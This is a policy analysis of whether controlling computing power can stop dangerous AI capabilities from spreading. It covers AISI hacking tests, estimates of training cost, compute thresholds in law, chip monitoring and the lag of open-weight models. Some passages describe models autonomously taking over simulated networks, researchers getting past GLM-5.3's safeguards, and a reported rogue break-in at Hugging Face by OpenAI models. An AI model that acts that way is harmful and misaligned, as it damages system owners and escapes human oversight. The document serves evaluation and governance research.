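The evidence with the clearest dates is about hacking, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested in AI models since 2023. Its most demanding tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must link many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

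Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos then finished every range AISI had at the time, including one with industrial equipment that Mythos Preview had failed to finish.

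AISI had planted weaknesses in those networks for the models to find. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The details below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

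| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The security company Irregular got less complete results when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category.

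OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. Irregular's results suggest that a model can qualify for the rating and still fail against some targets.

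In an attack with many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn occasional success into near certainty. With a 96.3% chance of success at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, the whole attack succeeds about three times in ten. With a 99.9% chance, it succeeds about 97 times in a hundred. A developer may make that gain without intending to. The Decoder reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a small group that wants a capable hacking model probably has to pay for most of a capable general model too.

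### What those models took to train

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how much compute these models needed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, but Mythos may be an exception. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, supposes that Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that methods introduced since then are about three times as efficient, so a developer using them could match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP. That would cost about $190 million at $2.74 per H100-hour, still more than a small group could afford. These guesses deserve little weight, since Nesov's estimate for Opus 4 was probably far too high.

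Even less is known about the Astra models. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more than either. Some estimates for older models don't help either. For example, Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from the model's benchmark scores, so it would be circular to use that figure to work out how much compute those scores require.

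A large training run doesn't guarantee a dangerous capability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. At that time, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Fourteen months later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. By then, its developer was training most of its models with less compute than Grok 3 had used.

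Open-weight models allow a firmer estimate, though they are less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Z.ai trained its earlier model GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the six-times rule, that took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or $13 million of computing. If GLM-5.2 uses the same base model, another developer could reproduce it for about $44 million, including staff and failed runs.

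GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. With the methods available to Z.ai in early 2026, 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining was apparently not enough to take over even a weakly defended network. If Nesov's figure is roughly right, 3 × 10^26 FLOP was enough with Anthropic's methods. The second figure is more than 40 times the first, and because the two companies used different methods, the true requirement could lie outside that range.

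A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can complete tasks between a third and a little over half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, and AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict when open-weight models will match them.

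### Harms that need only a small model

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that rules aimed at very large models overlook the harm that small ones can do. Puri, a researcher at RAND, counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, because ordinary computers can increasingly run models of that size.

Puri used test scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard to see how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. To avoid relying on a single unusual model, Puri used the size that a quarter of the models reaching that score fell below. For an average score of 35%, this size shrank about tenfold in a year.

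Training did not necessarily become ten times cheaper, because developers often improve small models by training them on much more text, which adds to the cost. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests. The data are old, too, since Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025.

The second part of the study estimates the computing needed to run harmful campaigns. Puri worked out roughly how much text, audio and imagery would be required for historical cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice-cloning scams and deepfakes. Puri then measured how much work an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, had to do to generate such material. The size of the model and the amount of material were uncertain, so Puri repeated the calculation with many values for each.

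One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign, and neither chip was under export controls. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates. Puri also measured five ordinary uses of AI, including spam detection and transcribing customers' calls. Each needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to prevent the campaigns would also prevent legitimate work.

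The simulation assumes that a small model's output would be good enough. Puri concedes that this is not fully proven, but cites experiments that make it plausible. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. In others, people identified AI-generated faces and voices correctly only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the simulation covers only the cost of generating material. A fraudster also needs victims, accounts and a way to collect the money, and the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour can stop a campaign at those points.

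Training such a model is cheap by the standards of this field. Meta trained Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. This took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $160,000 at today's prices for rented computing. The weights are free to download, so people can use the model without paying to train it.

### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from biological data instead of text. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, models the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, as a language model predicts the next word. Scientists use these models to study mutations and design new molecules.

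The largest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025). *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) reports that the largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-times rule.

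| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute bill at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein structure | about 10^20 | $200 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | $2.1 million |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | about 2.2 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| GLM-5 | Language, open-weight | about 6.8 × 10^24 | $13 million |
| Fable 5 | Language, closed | 3 × 10^26 (a guess) | $580 million |

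The leading biological models took about as much compute as a small language model, and perhaps a hundredth as much as a frontier one. A group with $20 million could probably afford a training run that size, if it had people who understood both the biology and the engineering. But the table doesn't rank the models by danger. Evo 2 and ESM3 are research tools, and nobody has shown that either lets a user cause mass harm.

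Developers sometimes leave hazardous material out of the training data of the models they release, but outside researchers have found that further training can restore some of the missing ability. Leaving this material out still makes misuse harder, especially for people without the relevant expertise.

### What a model doesn't supply

Some researchers doubt that a model's training cost is a good guide to biological risk, because a biological attack requires materials, practical skill and repeated testing as well as information. Written instructions often omit the small adjustments that experienced laboratory workers make, and a beginner may not notice when a step has gone wrong.

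The most rigorous recent test of this argument is a preregistered randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for a difficult virology project. About half could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

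Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices finish the whole project, but with only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The group with language models did have a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded against 55% of the group without models, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

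Results differ for biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and did better than experts on some tests. These results and the earlier ones can both be true, because knowing the right answer is only part of carrying out an experiment.

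The laboratory trial is better evidence about what a novice could do in the summer of 2025 than about what one could do now. Models have improved greatly since then, and a newer one might help correct a beginner's mistake that earlier ones missed. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from a model that helps with planning or design. But it shows that high scores on biology tests can greatly overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

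### More computation at run time

A model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses after training. It can use more by reasoning for longer, making several attempts and choosing the best, or working for hours with software tools. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

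Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. Cheaper models allow many more attempts for the same money. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculates that a 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. If each independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 76%.

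A hundred million tokens sounds like a lot, but it takes little compute compared with training. For DeepSeek V3, at two operations per active parameter for each token, it comes to 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about one part in 450,000 of the compute used to pretrain it. (Attention adds to this, especially when the model has to keep track of a long record of its own work.)

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and run-time computation for AI players of the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a player to use about 15 times less computation during play without getting worse. For players of equal strength, this means that

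**run-time compute × (training compute)^1.18 ≈ constant**

A Hex-playing model trained with a hundredth of the compute would need about 225 times as much computation during play to match the original. Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so the same ratio is unlikely to hold for hacking or biology. But the tradeoff shows why a training-compute threshold, such as those in some laws, can't correspond to a fixed level of danger. A model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it if it uses more computation when it runs.

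Measuring a model's pretraining loss instead of its training compute wouldn't solve this problem, because pretraining loss doesn't account for how long a model works on a task or the gains from reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would wait to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures.

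Extra computation can't always make up for weaker training. GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones with tokens left, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. More attempts won't help if a model has no chance of completing a step. Repetition also works best when a failed attempt uses few resources and success is easy to recognise. It is usually clear at once whether a hacking model has gained access to a computer, but a biological design may look right on the screen and still fail in the laboratory, where each test takes time, materials and skill.

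## Whether control of computing power can replace control of models

Even a group that doesn't need a provider's permission needs chips. Training with 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s for a month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons to think governments could intervene at this point. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so officials can detect them. Few companies make advanced chips, so sellers can turn buyers away. Computing operations can also be counted, unlike ideas.

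Controlling computing power could replace controlling models only for capabilities that still need a large training run. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model can take less than two days on one H100, and many people rent that much computing power for ordinary reasons. Controls on chips would therefore do little to stop a group that starts from a suitable open-weight model.

### Compute thresholds in law

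A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties.

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Ended in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal for new laws | 10^25 FLOP, plus a test of revenue or spending | Published in June 2026 |

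The EU presumes that any general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 similarly requires safety frameworks and incident reports. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, for example by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Some provisions start only in 2027, according to National Law Review. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have enacted. Bills in Congress were still pending in late November.

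A fixed threshold goes out of date as budgets grow and algorithms improve. With larger budgets, more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that more than a hundred models will exceed such thresholds by the end of 2028. For this reason, some researchers whom Ansari cites want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. With better algorithms, however, a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warns that efficiency gains could make it a worse one.

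Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the strongest models of early 2025. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Many small groups could pay for a training run of that size, though not for all the research behind it.

The largest training run a small group could realistically afford, about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold and far below California's. A group planning an attack won't report its run to anyone, so the difference hardly matters in that case. Ansari points out that regulators have relied on developers to report their own compute and have no independent technical way to check it.

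Compute thresholds are more useful for helping governments learn about risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to get evidence about risks from the companies that have it. If large developers have to test their models and disclose the results, governments learn earlier which capabilities are about to spread.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Governments could require companies that rent out chips to verify who their customers are, as banks must. Executive Order 14110 did this for foreign customers of US cloud companies. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed, a hundred times as many as a small group needs to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in a month.

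Cloud companies already record most of the relevant information for billing, including how many chip-hours a customer uses and how the chips are connected. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that these companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and the warning came at a tenth of it, a customer would trigger the warning after about 700,000 H100-hours. Most of the runs a small group could afford, except the cheapest, would reach that level.

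A warning based on computing use would show only that somebody was training a large model, which is legal and usually harmless. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but these don't reveal what the model is for. The cloud company would have to judge that from the customer's identity and stated purpose. Each company also sees only the computing that a customer buys from it, so companies would need to share records.

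Even so, customer checks suit this problem better than any other control on chips. Most researchers who study compute monitoring assume the opponent is a government with its own data centres and intelligence service. A few dozen people who must rent a thousand chips from a business are much easier to notice. Ansari thinks the checks need some engineering but no new research.

### Tracking the chips themselves

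Customer checks don't apply to a group that buys its own chips. A thousand H100s cost about $26 million in 2025, excluding servers and electricity, so a group near the top of the budget range could afford them. Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, but they don't by themselves show where a chip goes after the sale.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden building may be hard to find. Inspectors could start now by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

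New chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so the system's reliability would depend on how well that key was protected.

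A more ambitious idea is an on-chip meter that counts operations and stops the chip when a licence runs out. One design would divide this job among 10,000 small blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together would amount to at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had the meters.

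Even on the faster schedule, the meters would take five and a half years, which is slow compared with the fall in training costs. By then, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen more than 400-fold at the lowest estimate of catch-up progress, threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10^23, which 230 H100s could supply in a month. The meters would come too late for today's capabilities, though they might help with whatever was new at the frontier by then.

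### Barnett's regime and how it could fail

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines these instruments into one system. Barnett examines whether governments could still halt AI development if they later decided they had to, but doesn't ask them to halt it now. The paper covers any AI that could cause a catastrophe or help build another AI that could, a much broader danger than misuse by small groups.

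Governments would prohibit training runs above a threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that undermined the threshold, such as work on more capable general-purpose AI. Each country would open its sites to inspection by the others, and people could go on using existing models.

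Barnett concentrates on training because it is the easiest stage to detect. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every cluster that could run it.

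The paper lists 15 ways to lose this option and grades them by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Reversal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new kind of AI or heavier computation at run time makes training thresholds obsolete; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can sustain itself without people |
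| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; training across scattered computers becomes practical; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries |
| Possible | Someone subverts the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspection; threats of enforcement aren't credible |

Governments can in principle buy back or confiscate chips, but they can't recall a published method. As algorithms improve, training a model with a given capability takes less computing power, so regulators have to lower the legal threshold for oversight. Eventually, the training runs they want to control fit on clusters too small to monitor.

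Barnett concedes that compute control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. That may be years away. A consumer chip with a fifth of the H100's speed would perform about 2.5 × 10^21 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the compute needed would fall to that level in nearly ten years if it dropped threefold a year, or in just under four at MIRI's median rate of sixteenfold a year. Such a chip also has too little memory to train a large model easily.

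Control over a funded group would fail much earlier, since the group could use as many chips as the rules left unmonitored.

| Largest unmonitored cluster | Training compute in six months (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 10^23 |
| 100 H100s | 6 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 H100s | 6 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 H100s | 6 × 10^25 |

Z.ai's GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. To prevent another developer from repeating that run within six months, governments would have to monitor clusters as small as about 1,100 chips. If the compute needed fell threefold the next year, that threshold would drop to fewer than 400 chips.

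### What the regime would cost

Lowering the limit on computing power restricts more people who pose no danger, such as the researchers at Ai2, who used 1,024 H100s. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns that Puri studied would stop even spam filters.

Barnett acknowledges that the measures could become intrusive. Internet providers might have to look for suspicious data transfers, and officials might regularly interview AI researchers about their work. Inspectors from rival countries might need access to military data centres. If governments couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off and lose the benefits of existing AI. In extreme cases, they might use military force against a country that refused to comply.

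Barnett also wants governments to restrict small buyers' purchases of chips and encourage these buyers to rent from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to track, but it would give those companies more control over who can do research, the kind of concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

The restrictions on research look like the weakest part of the regime. Barnett's earlier study showed that researchers can develop many important methods with only eight H100s. Controls on chips could hardly stop work on that scale, so the regime would have to monitor researchers instead. Barnett hopes this is manageable because few people can advance the frontier and a government might attract attention if it moved them into a secret programme. Monitoring people would no longer help if AI systems could do the research.

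Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors didn't face a task that grew every year as bombs became easier to build. The recent record in the United States is also discouraging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had made little progress by June 2026, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law.

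Political attitudes to AI regulation may be changing. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on them with the legislature in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). However, these measures would apply to AI companies, and the state wouldn't know to regulate a small group with its own model.

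Barnett responds to the problem of cost by arguing that the first steps are cheap. Without restricting anyone's training, governments can record where chips are, keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries, fund research on monitoring and talk to China. Barnett would take these steps early because nobody can predict when the option of controlling computing power will disappear. They are worth considering even for someone who would reject the full regime, because they also make export controls and customer checks work better.

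### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP renewed the argument over compute thresholds. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) describes Sam McCandlish's post on the consequences for policy. Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it had recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers, because a higher threshold on its own could miss very capable models.

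McCandlish cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a case that the 10^26 threshold left unregulated. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the break-in. McCandlish added that regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run.

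David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized the lower threshold a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said it would burden smaller developers and was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he warned that a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

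Sacks has a point about rising budgets, since 10^25 FLOP of computing now costs only about $19 million. But a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Anthropic's June proposal would also exempt any developer that had neither $500 million in AI revenue nor $1 billion in research spending. If the bill kept those tests, it would not cover most startups or any small group. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

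On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One of these, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner, and backslashN suspected that they might already be dangerous. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as the planners had hoped.

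Vladimir Nesov replied that whether control of compute can replace control of models depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that matching Fable 5 would take 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy 10,000 H100s for about ten months, and governments would have a fair chance of noticing it.

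Nesov and backslashN can both be right, about different capabilities. If Nesov's figure is even roughly correct, monitoring could still cover attempts to reproduce the strongest models of 2026. BackslashN's worry is justified for a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost only tens of millions of dollars even with the methods of early 2025. As training gets cheaper, more capabilities move beyond what monitoring can cover, and a plan that publishes every new method would speed this up.

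### Training across scattered computers

Monitoring large clusters will detect large training runs only if those runs need a large cluster. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange data over links far faster than the internet. Developers can work around the slower connections between sites by letting each site train by itself for a while before combining the results.

Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model this way in 2024, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP and would cost about $115,000 at recent rental prices. Spreading out the chips slowed training only modestly. The company reported that they spent 83% of their time computing when the sites were on different continents, and 96% when all were in the United States. At 83%,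 a run needs about a fifth more chip-hours than it would if the chips never waited.

The penalty could be greater in a run a thousand times as large, which would have to synchronize a bigger model across more sites. But INTELLECT-1 is two years old, and Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups have continued to publish better methods, so the size of that run is weak evidence of what is possible now.

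Spreading training across several sites doesn't reduce the total compute a group has to pay for. A group that can rent a thousand chips in one place has no reason to accept the extra cost and difficulty, so the method matters mainly if governments begin to monitor large clusters and exempt small ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips might then do a large training run together, and that governments may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins.

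Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between clusters. For example, a set of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. In ordinary training, each site has to share an update for every parameter, or 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes each. Sending an answer to a user takes only a few bytes per word. A slow link would therefore let a company serve its customers while making it hard to use the chips in a larger training run. The limit would have to tighten as researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is why Barnett's regime would restrict that research too.

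## When access controls on a given capability stop mattering

Controls on chips and models both weaken as training gets cheaper. A small group can get a restricted capability once it can afford to train a model that has it, or once somebody releases one. The release usually comes first, often by a year or more.

### The wait until a group can train its own model

Suppose it costs K dollars today to train a model with some capability, and a group can spend B. Each year, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of g, and a dollar buys h times as many operations. After t years the cost is K ÷ (g × h)^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the wait:

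**t = ln(K ÷ B) ÷ ln(g × h)**

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, which is 28 times the budget of a group with $5 million. If hardware becomes 1.35 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms become 3 times more efficient, the cost of reaching the same capability falls 4.05-fold a year. The group could then afford it after ln(28) ÷ ln(4.05), or about 2.4 years.

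This covers only the final run. A group that copies published methods may spend about three times that amount on computing, and it also has to pay wages. With five engineers at $300,000 each, it would have $3.5 million left for computing in the first year, so the wait becomes

**t = ln[3K ÷ (B − wages)] ÷ ln(g × h)**

A specialised model shortens the wait because it reduces K. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a model with only the dangerous skill needs a tenth of the compute.

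| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Final run only | Full cost | Full cost, specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 6× | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 20× | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 60× | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Paying fifteen engineers would take $4.5 million of the $5 million budget, and the waits for the general model would then range from 1.5 to 4.8 years.

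The result depends much less on K than on g. At $2.74 per H100-hour, the run costs $190 million, which adds one to three months. Across Scher's 80% range for g, from 2 to 200, the wait for the final run alone is between seven months and 3.4 years.

### What could make the estimate wrong

The formula's most important assumption is that new methods become public. A group that gets each method a year late waits 9 to 11 months longer, and one that could rely only on cheaper chips would wait 11 years for the final run.

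It also assumes that g stays constant. If the compute needed fell sixfold in the first year but only twofold a year after that, the group would wait 2.2 years instead of 1.6. Progress could also speed up. A rate measured on general benchmarks may be wrong for a particular skill, since the yearly fall in Scher's data varied greatly between capability levels.

Chip prices matter less, unless methods improve slowly. If a dollar bought no more computing each year, the wait would be 3.0 years at the lowest rate of improvement in the table and still about 0.8 years at the highest. Rental prices rose in the year to October 2026, so the 1.35 figure may be optimistic for a group that rents.

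K is the least certain input for most dangerous capabilities, because the companies that have them don't publish their training compute. Some capabilities may cost less than B from the start, as AlphaFold did. The formula then gives a negative number, which means cost was never a barrier for the group.

A group that can afford the model still needs time to build it. Arcee took six months to build Trinity Large and its smaller models, so a realistic estimate adds at least a few months to every figure in the table.

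### The wait for someone else's release

A group that uses an open-weight model only has to wait for a better-funded developer to catch up and publish its model's weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

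Other measures of general ability show a similar lag between closed and open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. At any given time, the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

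Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for individual releases by counting the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
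| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, 2026, was still the best open-weight model on December 3, when its lag had reached 93 days.

These figures cover only the gaps that open models have already closed. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody knows how long an open model will take to reach 368, and open models may take much longer than average to match some abilities. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them more time to warn defenders.

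The strongest open models need a data centre, so people who want to run a model at home have to wait longer for a given capability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months before. The lag may have grown since then. Gemma 4 was about 16 months behind in April 2026, although another small model may have done better.

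### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Hacking is the clearest case of a restricted capability spreading this way. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated software exploits by itself. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

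Anthropic sells a competing model, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) independently reports that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent versions of Firefox using public security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. This took about $1,000 of computing per version and no extra training.

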